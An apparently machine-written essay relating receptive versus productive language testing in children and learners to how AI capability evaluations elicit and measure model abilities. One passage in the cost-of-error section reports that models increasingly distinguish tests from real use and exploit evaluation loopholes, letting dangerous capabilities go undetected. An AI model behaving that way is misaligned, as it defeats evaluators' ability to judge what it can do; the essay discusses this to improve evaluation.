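# Receptive and Productive Competence: What the Gap Between Understanding and Producing Says About AI Capability Evaluations

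## Understanding, producing, and the question for AI testing

People usually understand words before they can say them, and linguists have long tested the two abilities separately. A two-year-old might point to the gazelle among four pictures when her father says "gazelle", though nobody has ever heard her use the word. When she sees a live gazelle at the zoo a week later, she might say "doggy" or nothing. Testers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can see a similar pair of results. Suppose a tester shows a model a short program with a security flaw, lists four possible problems, and asks which one the program has. The model picks the right one. But when the tester pastes the same program into a new session and asks for a review, the model writes a page of sensible remarks about naming and speed without mentioning the flaw.

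### Two ways of knowing a word

Receptive knowledge is what a person or model can recognise or interpret correctly when someone presents it. Productive knowledge is what a person or model can supply unaided when the situation calls for it. By the picture test, the girl has receptive knowledge of "gazelle", but no one has seen her show productive knowledge of it. The comprehension–production gap is the difference between the same learner's receptive and productive scores.

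Psychologists test receptive and productive knowledge with different tasks. In *Word Learning*, an encyclopedia article on how children acquire vocabulary, Frank (2024) gives looking at the picture that matches a spoken word as a receptive task and naming a picture as a productive one. Frank offers two reasons why young children understand more than they say. Speech is hard to master, and children can sometimes understand a word well enough while knowing only part of its meaning. A child may know that a gazelle is an animal without knowing which animal. The girl with the four pictures could have chosen correctly with only that knowledge, since the other three showed a cup, a shoe and a ball. If they had shown a goat, a deer and a zebra, she might have pointed to any of the four. Partial knowledge is knowledge of this sort, which is enough for some tests of an item but not for others.

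A second pair of terms, recognition and recall, concerns memory. Recognition is picking out the right answer when it is in view, and recall is retrieving it when it is not. Someone who cannot think of the capital of Kazakhstan may still spot Astana in a list of five cities. This pair overlaps with receptive and productive knowledge but is not the same. An English speaker learning German who reads *Löffel* and has to say what it means uses receptive knowledge, because the German word is on the page, but has to recall the meaning, because no options are given. Between the picture test and the zoo, the girl goes from hearing the word to saying it, and also from choosing among options to having none. A gap between two such tests could come from either change. In the example of the program and its flaw, the main change is that the list of options is removed.

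### Competence and performance

All such tests rely on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made standard. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. A man who changes his plan mid-sentence and ends with a plural verb after a singular subject still knows how English agreement works, so his error is one of performance. Chomsky argued that performance would reflect competence directly only in an idealised speaker, unaffected by memory limits, distraction, shifting attention or plain error. Linguists studying real speakers have to infer the system of rules from the imperfect behaviour it helps to produce, and Chomsky pointed out that a child learning the language faces the same problem.

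Understanding and speaking are both kinds of performance, so the distinction between them is different from the earlier one between competence and performance. Chomsky insisted that a grammar is a model of neither the speaker nor the hearer. It describes, as neutrally as possible, the knowledge that both draw on, while the theory of performance covers how a hearer works out a sentence as well as how a speaker puts one together. Comprehension can fail even in someone whose knowledge is sound. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped" obeys the rules of English, but most people get lost in it. The girl's pointing and the model's choice from four options are also performances. A recognition test therefore provides a second piece of behaviour, not direct access to the underlying knowledge, and its different conditions may help as well as hinder.

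Chomsky was writing about human knowledge of language, and some readers will object to applying the word "knowledge" to a machine. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this objection by redefining performance and competence. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Philosophers still dispute what it means to have a capability. A student who cheats can pass without knowing the subject, and a student who knows it can fail from nerves, so they conclude that success does not prove competence and failure does not disprove it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers look for tricks behind a language model's successes but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

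The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite errors in judging a model's abilities. One is anthropomorphism, which is reading human-like abilities too readily into what a model writes. The other is dismissing an ability because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way, or holding the model to a standard that people would not meet either.

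### Task demands and validity

The nervous student has the knowledge but loses marks for another reason. When that reason comes from the test, developmental psychologists call it a task demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, note that their field has no precise definition of the term. They informally define it as a feature of the task that creates difficulties unrelated to the capacity being tested. For children, task demands typically involve memory, attention, or the need to hold back a tempting response. Sometimes the child does not understand the question.

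Removing task demands is different from making a test easier. In Hu and Frank's illustration, using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic harder. Keeping the numbers the same but putting them in a story about apples changes the task demands, because the child must now read the story and work out which sum to do. The story may raise or lower scores, but either way it changes how purely the test measures arithmetic.

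Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Task demands threaten validity by lowering scores below the test-taker's ability, while other features of a test raise them above it. A child who points at random among four pictures is right a quarter of the time, and one who knows only that a gazelle is an animal will pick it correctly if the other pictures show no animals. The same score can also be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Pointing to the gazelle is decent evidence that a child connects the word with animals, but poor evidence that she could tell a gazelle from a deer.

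What counts as a task demand depends on what the tester wants to know, and this distinction matters for AI. To name a gazelle, the girl has to pronounce the word, which nobody would count as part of knowing what it means. In the program review, the model had to decide, with no hint, that security was worth checking. That decision is perhaps an extra demand if the tester wants to know whether the model has information about this type of flaw. But if the tester wants to know whether the model can find flaws that nobody has pointed out, noticing them is most of the ability, and giving the model a list of four candidates removes most of what is being tested.

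### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. To get writing out of it, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

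P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The model assigns some probability to many answers it will never write, and a tester with access to these probabilities can look them up.

The same model can pass a test when it chooses between answers and usually fail when it has to write one. Take one of the puzzles Hu and Frank gave to models: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Suppose a model gives "$1.50" a probability of 20 per cent and "$3" a probability of 10 per cent, with the other 70 per cent spread over everything else it might write, such as other sums or the puzzle restated. If the tester compares only those two answers, which is called a forced choice, the model passes. If the tester lets the model write its own answer,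 it gets the puzzle right about one time in five. To choose correctly, the model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the other options, but to write it reliably, it has to give that answer a high probability overall.

In many other multiple-choice tests, the tester includes the options in the question and the model answers with a letter, A to D. The model then computes its probabilities from text that contains the options, so the options can change those probabilities, much as seeing "Astana" in print can jog a person's memory. The question about the program with four possible flaws was a test of this kind.

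The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and repeatedly adjust its numerical settings, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, they adjust the weights Θ to raise the sum, over all positions i in the text, of log P(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens; Θ). The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

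Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that responds to instructions. Developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also reward it for outputs that human raters prefer and, in mathematics and code, can reward it for results that a computer can check. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before giving a final answer. Post-training affects how much a model tends to write, what it leaves out, and which requests it declines. When a model does not write something, the cause may therefore be a gap in what it learned from text or the way later training shaped its answers, and the omission alone does not show which.

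*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), by Hu and Levy, suggests how the old distinction between competence and performance might apply to language models. On this view, if language models have competence at all, the natural place to look for it is in the probabilities they assign to strings of words, and performance is what they do in response to a prompt. This works well for grammar, where a tester can compare the probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect one. It is harder to apply to reviewing a program, because a good review can take thousands of forms and no single string represents the ability.

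### Capability evaluations and elicitation

A capability evaluation is a test meant to establish what an AI model can do. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring, and many of those are multiple-choice. Others ask for a free response. Others have the model work as an agent on a task with many steps, inside software called scaffolding that lets it use tools and keep notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The tester sets those conditions, so the definition leaves a good deal open.

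Elicitation means using prompts, repeated sampling, tools or further training to bring out the best a model can do. Testers use it to look for latent capabilities, which are abilities a model has but does not show under ordinary testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art methods that minimize under-elicitation and match what potential misusers of the model could manage themselves. Its examples include giving the model more computation during the test, better scaffolding and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

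*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published research on AI performance, states that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't explain how the researchers elicited the performance. Help can also go too far. A parent who offers "ga…" may bring out a word the child already has, but one who repeats "gazelle" until the child copies it has taught her the word. Fine-tuning can likewise teach a model an ability instead of revealing one it already had.

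### The question, and the cost of a wrong answer

Does success on a recognition test show that a model has an ability even when it fails to produce the answer itself? In the security flaw example, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may be able to find such flaws but have missed this one because the request for a review was vague. It may know enough to reject the three wrong descriptions but not enough to find the flaw without a list. Or the list may have given the answer away, for instance because only one option mentioned anything that appears in the program. All three explanations predict that the model would miss the flaw in the review and then pick the right description, so these two results can't distinguish between them.

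If the tester relies on the failed review but the model had the ability after all, a developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and someone with more patience and better prompts will discover the ability. Bengio and colleagues describe another way this can happen. It has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Missing a useful ability also does harm. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tries a small, dated model on medical cases, with no tools and no reasoning steps, and reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The imagined study does not test whether a stronger model with better elicitation would pass, but a newspaper shortens the finding to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it reasonably concludes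 that such systems are no help.

A tester who relies on the multiple-choice result may credit a model with an ability it lacks. If the ability is dangerous, the developer may restrict a harmless model, and a government may act on a threat that does not exist. Bengio and colleagues note that policymakers who act too early risk adopting ineffective or harmful measures. If the ability is useful, people will rely on it. A hospital could buy a system that picks the right diagnosis from five options, then find that it never suggests that diagnosis when given only a patient's notes. A software company that replaces its security reviewers because of a multiple-choice score will ship flaws that the model fails to find on its own.

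## How linguists test what people know but do not say

Some people understand far more language than their speech suggests. *Is Language Acquired Through Imitation?* (Whitehurst and Vasta, 1975) cites a boy, described by the linguist Eric Lenneberg in 1962, who was physically unable to speak but understood complex grammar as a mature listener would. It also mentions a healthy child with severely delayed speech who scored in the normal range on a test that required only comprehension. Anyone who judged these children by what they said would have concluded that they knew little or no language.

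To find what people know but do not say, a tester has to rely on behaviour other than speech. A parent can tick items on a list, or the child can look, point, move toys or answer yes or no. Each method has its own errors, so the measured size of a comprehension–production gap depends partly on which tests the researcher compared.

### Asking the parents

For children under three, researchers very often ask the parents. The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories are long checklists on which parents tick the words their child knows. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions* (Laudańska, van der Venne and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main forms the checklists have in most languages. The form for ages 8 to 18 months has about 400 words, and the parent marks whether the child understands each one and whether the child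 says it. The form for 16 to 36 months has about 680 words in American English, but it scores only the words the child says. By 2025 researchers had adapted the checklists into more than 100 languages.

The standard forms give no comprehension score past 18 months, so nobody can compute a gap from them. The form for younger children has no way to record a word that a child says but does not understand. Belteki, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *A Concurrent Validity Study of the Mullen Scales of Early Learning (MSEL)*, used a version with one box for "understand only" and another for "understand and speak". They counted the words in both boxes as receptive vocabulary and the words in the second box as productive vocabulary, so a child's receptive score could never be lower than her productive score. If a boy says "bye-bye" whenever anyone claps, with no idea what it means, his mother has no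 accurate box to tick. A researcher who finds comprehension ahead on this form can learn from the size of the gap but not from its direction.

Parents also have to decide what counts as understanding a word. Belteki and colleagues point out that this is harder to define than saying a word, because parents must infer it from what the child does. A girl who fetches her shoes when her father says "Get your shoes, we're going out" may know the word "shoes", or she may have seen him pick up her coat. Saying a word is easier to observe, but some parents tick a word even when the child uses a synonym or only attempts it, while others don't.

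A trained examiner can avoid some of these problems, but then the child has to cooperate with a stranger. Belteki and colleagues compared the checklist with the Mullen Scales of Early Learning, which an examiner administers in a laboratory, in 720 children aged 14 months, most of whom had an older sibling with autism. They cite earlier work in which autistic children spent less time engaged with the Mullen tasks than other children, and lower engagement was associated with lower scores, so willingness to take part is a task demand for those children. The two methods also differ in what they count, since the Mullen expressive language scale credits babbling and a word checklist would not.

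Another study that Belteki and colleagues cite found close agreement between the two methods in autistic children aged two to four, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.95. Correlations this high mean both methods put the children in nearly the same order, but the methods could still give very different estimates of how many more words the children understand than say.

### Watching where a child looks

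The looking-while-listening procedure tests whether babies too young to point reliably understand a word. A child sees two pictures side by side, such as a ball and a shoe, and hears "Look at the ball! Can you find it?" while a camera records her eyes. Researchers add up the time she spends looking at either picture in a fixed period after the word "ball" begins, and score accuracy as the share of that time she spends on the ball. They measure reaction time, which is how long she takes to switch to the ball, only if she was looking at the shoe when the word began.

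In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues pooled 26 datasets from Peekbank, an open database of these experiments. The datasets covered 2,555 English-speaking children between six months and six years old. Older children recognised words faster, more accurately and more consistently. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of age, so children improved about as much between one and two as between two and four. Children who recognised words quickly and accurately also tended to have larger vocabularies, as reported by their parents. These results suggest that children keep getting better at recognising a word for years after they first show signs of knowing it.

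A child who looks at random in an eye-tracking test will score 50 per cent for accuracy, but a score of 65 per cent does not mean that a child knows 65 per cent of the words. She may know "ball" and still glance at the shoe, or she may never have heard the word and stare at the ball because it is red. Researchers can correct for a picture's appeal by using it as the target in some trials and as the distractor in others, but they have not agreed on how long to measure for. Frank and colleagues compared windows ending two and four seconds after the word began, and preferred the longer one because its scores rose more clearly with age and correlated better with other measures.

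Each child also provides little data. The average session in the pooled data had about 15 trials, only five or six of which gave a reaction time. Frank and colleagues note that most experimenters choose words that children of the age being tested reportedly already understand and say. The procedure therefore measures how readily a child recognises familiar words, but gives little information about how many words she knows.

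### Pointing, acting out and judging

Once children can point, a tester can say a word or sentence and have them choose the matching picture. In a vocabulary test, the result depends on the other pictures, since a child who doesn't know the word "gazelle" may still pick the gazelle if the rest are household objects. A grammar test needs sentences that children can't work out from the words alone. A three-year-old who hears "The apple was eaten by the boy" needs to know only "apple", "eaten" and "boy", because only the boy could do the eating. "The dog was chased by the cat" is a better test because either animal could do the chasing. Testers are also limited to differences they can draw, such as one dog versus two, and it is hard to draw the difference between "she ate" and "she has eaten".

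Act-out tasks use toys instead of pictures. The tester puts some toys on the table and says "Make the horse kick the cow", and the child has to act out the event herself. She has no list of answers to choose from, so there is no fixed chance of guessing right, though a child with two animals in front of her and a verb she knows will still get it right fairly often. The toys can also influence what a child does. A two-year-old told to put the box on the block may put whichever is smaller on top. Longer instructions are also harder to remember. If a child hears "Before you pat the dog, push the car" and pats the dog first, she may have misunderstood "before" or just started with what she heard first.

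In a truth-value judgment task, the child only has to agree or disagree. An experimenter acts out a short story with toys, a puppet says what happened, and the child tells the puppet whether it was right. Researchers can test subtle points of meaning this way because the story can make a sentence true on one reading and false on another. But young children tend to say yes, so the experimenter needs false statements as well as true ones. Children also sometimes reject true statements. When shown three boys on three ponies and a fourth pony with no rider, some reject "Every boy is riding a pony" and point to the spare pony. They may have misunderstood "every", or they may think the puppet should have mentioned the spare pony.

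Linguists usually test adults' grammar with grammaticality judgments, in which a person is shown a sentence and asked whether it is acceptable. They often use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect and only one of which is acceptable, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". This method can test knowledge that may never come up in conversation, but people's judgments depend on more than their grammar. They reject correct sentences that are hard to follow and accept some that don't make sense when examined closely, such as "More people have been to Berlin than I have". A language learner with plenty of time may apply a textbook rule that she never uses when speaking. Two- and three-year-olds tend to object to what a sentence says before they object to its grammar, so a tester cannot assume that "no" means the child found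 the sentence ungrammatical. Asking the child to correct the sentence would show what she objected to, but it would turn the test into one of production.

### Getting people to speak

Picture naming is the productive counterpart of picture selection. The tester shows a child a drawing of a rabbit and asks "What's this?" A child who doesn't say "rabbit" may not know the word, but she may also be shy, be unable to pronounce it, or think the drawing is of a dog. If she says "bunny", the tester has to decide whether that counts.

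In elicited production, researchers test grammar by setting up a situation that calls for a particular form. In the best-known example, from 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a made-up creature and told them it was a "wug". She then showed them two and had them finish the sentence "There are two ___". Since no child could have heard "wugs" before, one who said it must have had some way of forming plurals. With real words, the tester can't rule out memory. Other structures are harder to elicit. A tester who wants to hear a passive may ask what happened to the dog, but "The cat chased it" is also a good answer, and a child who gives it may still know the passive.

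Imitation tests production, but a child may manage short sentences by parroting. Children tend to rebuild longer sentences using their own grammar. In an example Whitehurst and Vasta repeat, an adult said "John who cried came to my party" and the child answered "John cried and he came to my party." She had evidently understood the sentence, but she did not reproduce the relative clause. Whitehurst and Vasta conclude that children's imitations on request can be more advanced than their ordinary speech, but that no evidence shows this for spontaneous imitations. The support for this second claim is weak, because it comes mainly from a 1964 study of five children that its author, Susan Ervin, called exploratory.

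Free speech samples come closest to showing what people supply unaided. A researcher records a child at home and lists the words and structures the child uses. But the recording will miss many of the rarer words in the child's speech. If she uses "ladder" once in every 2,000 words on average, the chance that it never appears in a 1,000-word recording is (1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Comparing the recording with a receptive test will therefore exaggerate the gap between what she understands and what she can say.

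### The 1963 study and its critics

In a 1963 experiment, Colin Fraser, Ursula Bellugi and Roger Brown tested three-year-olds' imitation, comprehension and production of ten grammatical contrasts. For each contrast, they made two sentences that differed only in that respect, with a picture to match each sentence. For direct and indirect objects, for example, a girl showed the dog the cat in one sentence and showed the cat the dog in the other.

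Whitehurst and Vasta describe the three tasks. In the imitation task, the experimenter read the sentences and the child repeated each one. In the comprehension task, the experimenter said both sentences and showed both pictures without indicating which went with which, then repeated the sentences one at a time while the child pointed. The production task began the same way, but then the experimenter pointed to each picture in turn and the child had to describe it. On all ten contrasts, the children scored highest on imitation, lower on comprehension and lowest on production. In 1967 Lovell and Dixon repeated the procedure with children aged two to six, and with intellectually disabled children aged six and seven, and found the same order.

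The production task was lenient in some ways. The child had just heard both sentences, so she could describe a picture by repeating one of them. If she remembered the sentences but didn't know which picture each one described, she could still match them correctly half the time by guessing. But she could also fail in more ways than when pointing. She would get no credit for saying "doggy" or talking about the girl's dress, while a child who has to point to one of two pictures can hardly give an irrelevant answer.

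In 1972 the journal that had published the experiment carried two replies in successive issues. Baird (1972), in *On the role of chance in imitation-comprehension-production test results*, discussed the role of chance in such comparisons. Fernald (1972), in *Control of grammar in imitation, comprehension, and production*, reanalysed the original experiment and concluded that its scoring procedures had artificially inflated the number of production errors. He then repeated the experiment. Comprehension scores were again higher than production scores under the original kind of scoring, but the two did not differ significantly when he removed the artifact.

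Scoring can create an apparent gap between comprehension and production. Suppose a girl can both understand and produce four contrasts out of ten. In the pointing task she gets those four right and about three of the other six by luck, so she scores about seven. In the describing task she gets the same four right and says something irrelevant about the rest, so she scores four. The tester reports a gap of about 30 percentage points, although the girl has none. Leaving out the irrelevant answers would not make the comparison fair, because she would then score four out of four in production and still about seven out of ten in comprehension.

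Fernald's reply is strong evidence that the 1963 study did not establish a gap between comprehension and production. Lovell and Dixon's replication does not answer his criticism, because repeating a procedure also repeats its faults. But Fernald did not show that three-year-olds can produce all the grammar they understand. An experiment can miss a real difference, particularly with young children, whose answers vary a good deal from moment to moment. He also tested grammatical contrasts, and the results may well differ for vocabulary.

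### Correcting for guessing

A tester can estimate the part that luck plays in a forced choice. Suppose a child knows a proportion k of the words on a test with n pictures per word. She gets all of those right, and by guessing blindly she also gets one in n of the others. Her expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/n

and solving for k gives

corrected score = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

Suppose a group of children scores 80 per cent when choosing which of two pictures matches a word, and 60 per cent when producing the same words. The gap looks like 20 points, but blind guessing between two pictures gives 50 per cent, so the corrected comprehension score is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The children knew 60 per cent of the words and guessed half of the rest correctly, which leaves no gap. With four pictures, the same 80 per cent would correct to about 73 per cent, leaving a gap of about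 13 points.

The chance of guessing right is sometimes harder to work out than it is here. In a task like the 1963 one, where a child points once for each of two sentences, she has one chance in four of getting both right if she guesses separately for each sentence. If she assumes that each picture goes with one of the sentences, as most people would, she has one chance in two. A tester who gives credit only for a correct pair has to know whether the child is making that assumption before correcting for guessing.

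The formula also treats every answer as either knowledge or a blind guess, which leaves out partial knowledge. On a four-picture test, a girl might fully know 40 per cent of the words, know enough about another 30 per cent to rule out two wrong pictures, and know nothing about the rest. She would score about 62.5 per cent (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.075), which the formula corrects to 50 per cent. That is too high if the tester wants to know how many words she fully knows, but too low if the tester wants to know how many she has any grasp of, which is 70 per cent.

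Correcting for guessing also increases random error. On a 20-item test with two pictures per item, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The correction divides by one half, which doubles the error to about 18 points. One child's corrected score on a short test is therefore close to useless, although an average over many children can be precise.

### Testing second-language learners

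Adults learning a language can read and write, so testers can cover many more words. The Vocabulary Levels Test, which the applied linguist Paul Nation devised in the 1980s, groups words by how common they are, from the 2,000 most frequent words of English up to the 10,000 level. The learner sees six words and three definitions, and matches a word to each definition. The words might be "anchor", "cousin", "fever", "ladder", "pepper" and "tunnel", and one of the definitions might be "a passage under the ground". A blind guess has a one in six chance of being right, but this rises to one in four if the learner already knows the answers to the other two definitions, because only four words are left.

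Laufer and Nation published a productive version of the matching test in 1999. The learner completes a word in a sentence, such as "The climbers ran out of rope halfway up the cl____." The first letters are meant to rule out other words that would fit, such as "mountain". Guessing "cliff" without knowing it is almost impossible, but the letters and the sentence may help learners recall a word they would never have thought of in conversation, so the test measures production with some help. Subtracting its score from the matching test score gives a rough measure of the gap, and a rougher one if the two tests use different words from the same frequency band.

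Lex30, which Meara and Fitzpatrick introduced in 2000, tests productive vocabulary without target words. The learner reads 30 common words and writes down what each one brings to mind. A learner might respond to "cook" with "food", "kitchen" and "simmer". The tester gives a point for every response outside the thousand or so most frequent words of English, so only "simmer" would score. The task is closer to free production than filling in a blank, and it takes much less time than collecting essays. But someone who knows "simmer" may write "food" because it came to mind first, so the score indicates how readily a learner produces uncommon words, but not which words the learner can't produce.

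Yes/no tests are quicker still. The learner goes through a list and ticks every word she knows. Since nothing stops her from ticking them all, the tester mixes in invented words that look like English, such as "flandle". Ticking a real word is a hit, and ticking an invented one is a false alarm. If the learner ticks unknown real words as often as she ticks invented ones, the proportion of real words she knows is

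(hits − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms)

where hits and false alarms are both proportions. A learner who ticks 70 per cent of the real words and 20 per cent of the invented ones gets (0.70 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 62.5 per cent. This is the guessing formula again, with the learner's own false-alarm rate in place of 1/n. The tester no longer has to assume how often she guesses, because the invented words provide an estimate. False statements do a similar job in a truth-value judgment task, where they show how often a child says yes regardless.

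The correction works best for cautious people. On a test with 20 invented words, a learner who ticks 90 per cent of the real words and 12 of the invented ones gets a corrected score of 75 per cent, and three more false alarms would lower it to 60. For a learner who ticks 70 per cent of the real words, going from no false alarms to three lowers the score only from 70 to about 65. False alarms can also come from knowledge. Someone who ticks the invented word "obsolation" may have taken it for a noun related to "obsolete", which requires more knowledge of English than leaving it blank.

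A tick also doesn't show that the person knows what the word means. A German speaker may tick "eventually" thinking it means "possibly", as the German *eventuell* does. The test still counts the word as known, and the invented words don't reveal the mistake.

### One word at four grades

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. A learner who goes from a matching test to a blank in a sentence loses the list of options, and may also face different words. In 2004 Batia Laufer and Zahava Goldstein tested the same words in four ways, by combining two choices. The learner starts from either the form of the word or its meaning, and either picks the answer from options or has to recall it. For an English speaker learning the German word *Löffel*, the four questions might be these:

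| What the learner has to do | Question |
|---|---|
| Recognise the meaning | *Löffel*: is it a fork, a spoon, a plate or a cup? |
| Recognise the form | "Spoon": is it *Gabel*, *Löffel*, *Teller* or *Tasse*? |
| Recall the meaning | What does *Löffel* mean in English? |
| Recall the form | What is the German for "spoon"? It begins with L. |

Laufer and Goldstein found that recalling the form was hardest, followed by recalling the meaning, and that both kinds of recognition were easier. They called the two questions that start from the meaning "active". But a learner who picks *Löffel* out of four German words has not supplied it, so only recalling the form shows productive knowledge, and even then the learner gets the first letter as a hint. The order of the questions also matters, because asking the multiple-choice questions first would show learners the words they are later supposed to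 recall.

With all four results for the same words, a tester can work out where a gap comes from. A learner might recognise the meaning of 85 words out of 100, recall the meaning of 60 and recall the form of 40. The first and last scores differ by 45 points. Correcting 85 per cent for guessing among four options gives 80 per cent, so luck accounts for 5 of those points. She loses another 20 when she has to recall the meaning without seeing any options, and the remaining 20 when she has to supply the German word instead of the English one. Only these last 20 points reflect the difference between understanding a word and producing it when both tests require recall.

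## How large the gap is in children, bilinguals and language learners

Researchers measure the gap between comprehension and production in several ways. The simplest is to subtract the number of words a person produces from the number she understands. A ratio gives the share of the words she understands that she can also produce. A delay is the time between understanding a word and being able to say it, or between understanding a certain number of words and being able to say that many. A standardised difference divides the gap between two average scores by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that researchers can compare tests that use different scales. A gap can grow by one measure and shrink by another, even in the same children.

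### First words

By 12 months, the average child understands about 78 words and says six, according to parent-checklist figures that Stokes, de Bree and colleagues (2019) cite in *Phonology, semantics, and the comprehension–expression gap in emerging lexicons*. By 18 months, she understands 262 and says 57. The gap nearly triples, from 72 words to 205, even though the share of understood words that she says rises from 8 to 22 per cent. Her spoken vocabulary grows more than ninefold and her receptive vocabulary only a little more than threefold, but the spoken one starts so small that it gains fewer words.

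Children with very different vocabularies can say almost the same share of the words they understand. In Guiyang, China, parents of twelve infants aged 13 to 16 months filled in the Mandarin checklist for *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants*. The infants understood 42 words on average and said nine, or 21 per cent. That share is almost the same as for the 18-month-olds above, but the gap is 33 words instead of 205.

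*Early lexical development* (Benedict, 1979), the classic source on the delay between understanding and saying words, compared the first 50 words that eight infants understood with the first 50 they said. On average, they understood 50 words at 13 months and said 50 at 18 months. They had begun to understand words at about nine months and to say them at about twelve, so the delay grew from about three months to five. With only eight infants, one late talker could shift these averages noticeably.

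In *Individual Differences and Their Implications for Theories of Language Development*, Bates, Dale and Thal (1995) used a much larger sample. It came from the study that set the American norms for the MacArthur-Bates checklists, in which the parents of 673 children aged 8 to 16 months completed the infant form. At 16 months, the children understood a mean of 191 words and said 64. The medians, which very talkative children affect much less, were 169 and 40. The number of words said was therefore 34 per cent of the number understood using the means, and 24 per cent using the medians. By either measure, 16-month-olds said about as many words as ten-month-olds understood (a mean of 67 and a median of 41), a delay of about six months.

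Few children are close to these averages. About 80 per cent of the 16-month-olds understood between 78 and 303 words. A tenth of them said at least 154 words, and another tenth said none. According to their parents, some children in the study understood more than 200 words without saying any. Part of this variation is error, and Bates and colleagues suspect that some parents tick a word as understood when the child merely pays attention and looks pleased. But the size of the gap also seems to be partly a lasting feature of the child. In an earlier study they cite, children who understood far more words than they said before the age of 20 months tended to show a similar imbalance in grammar at 28 months.

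The choice of words also affects the result. Stokes and colleagues studied 201 Dutch toddlers with an average age of 27 months, using 289 one-syllable words from a checklist. The toddlers said about 185 of the words and understood another 48, so they said 79 per cent of what they understood. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 22 per cent at 18 months, because short words tend to be among the first that children say and the list was limited to 289 words. At least one child said all of them, so her measured gap was zero, however many other words she understood but didn't say.

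The gap can also differ between verbs and nouns. Alcock (2017), in *Production Is Only Half the Story*, interviewed the parents of 208 infants learning two East African languages. Verbs made up 15 per cent of the first words the infants understood but less than 10 per cent of the first words they said. At those proportions, a child who understands 100 words and says 20 would understand 15 verbs and say at most one. She would say at most 7 per cent of the verbs she understands and at least 22 per cent of the other words.

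For a study published in 2012, Marc Bornstein and Charlene Hendricks used caregivers' reports on more than 100,000 children in sixteen developing countries. The survey asked only basic questions, such as whether the child seems to understand instructions and can say any recognisable words. Despite the large sample, researchers can use the answers only to compare the share of children who understand speech with the share who speak, not to work out how many more words a child understands than says.

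As children get older, the delay between understanding a new word and saying it can become very short. A five-year-old who hears an odd-looking toy called a "dax" may say "I want the dax" at once. But the difference in vocabulary remains. Clark, in *First Language Vocabulary Acquisition*, describes it as lifelong because speakers understand more varieties of their language than they can produce. For example, a Londoner may understand a Glaswegian perfectly well without being able to talk like one.

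### Bilingual children

Studies of bilingual children usually report the gap between comprehension and production as a difference in standardised scores. Test designers give a language test to a large norm group and convert the results so that every part of the test has the same average and standard deviation, which are 50 and 10 on the common T-scale. A child who scores 50 on both comprehension and production has a standardised gap of zero, even though she may well understand much more than she says, because that difference is usual in the norm group. A gap on this scale is therefore in addition to the ordinary one.

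Keller, Troesch and Grob (2015), in *A large receptive–expressive gap in bilingual children*, tested 406 children in Basel, aged about three and a half, who were learning German as a second language. For comprehension, the children pointed to whichever of four pictures matched a word or sentence. For production, they named or described pictures. They averaged 41.9 for comprehension and 31.8 for production, a gap of 10.1 points.

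Keller and colleagues report this 10.1-point gap as a standardised difference of d = 1.26, which is very large by the usual conventions, and also as about one standard deviation. Both figures are correct, but they use different standard deviations. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the children's individual gaps, about 8 points, gives 1.26. Dividing by the norm group's standard deviation of 10 gives 1.01. Dividing by the spread of these children's own test scores, about 11.4 points, would give 0.89.

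The choice of divisor can change which group has the larger gap. Children whose first language was English had a gap of 12.7 points, compared with 11.2 for those whose first language was Albanian. But individual gaps varied more among the English speakers, so their d was 1.13, compared with 1.68 for the Albanian speakers. The 13 Kurdish speakers had a gap of 6.4 points, about half that of the English speakers, but almost the same d. Keller and colleagues found no significant difference between the language groups, so these rankings deserve little weight.

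Nine in ten of the children scored higher for comprehension than for production, and 62 per cent did so by at least two-thirds of a standard deviation. Six per cent scored higher for production. The scores were relative to a norm group, so these children could still have understood more words than they said, and did not necessarily have a reverse gap, where production is better than comprehension.

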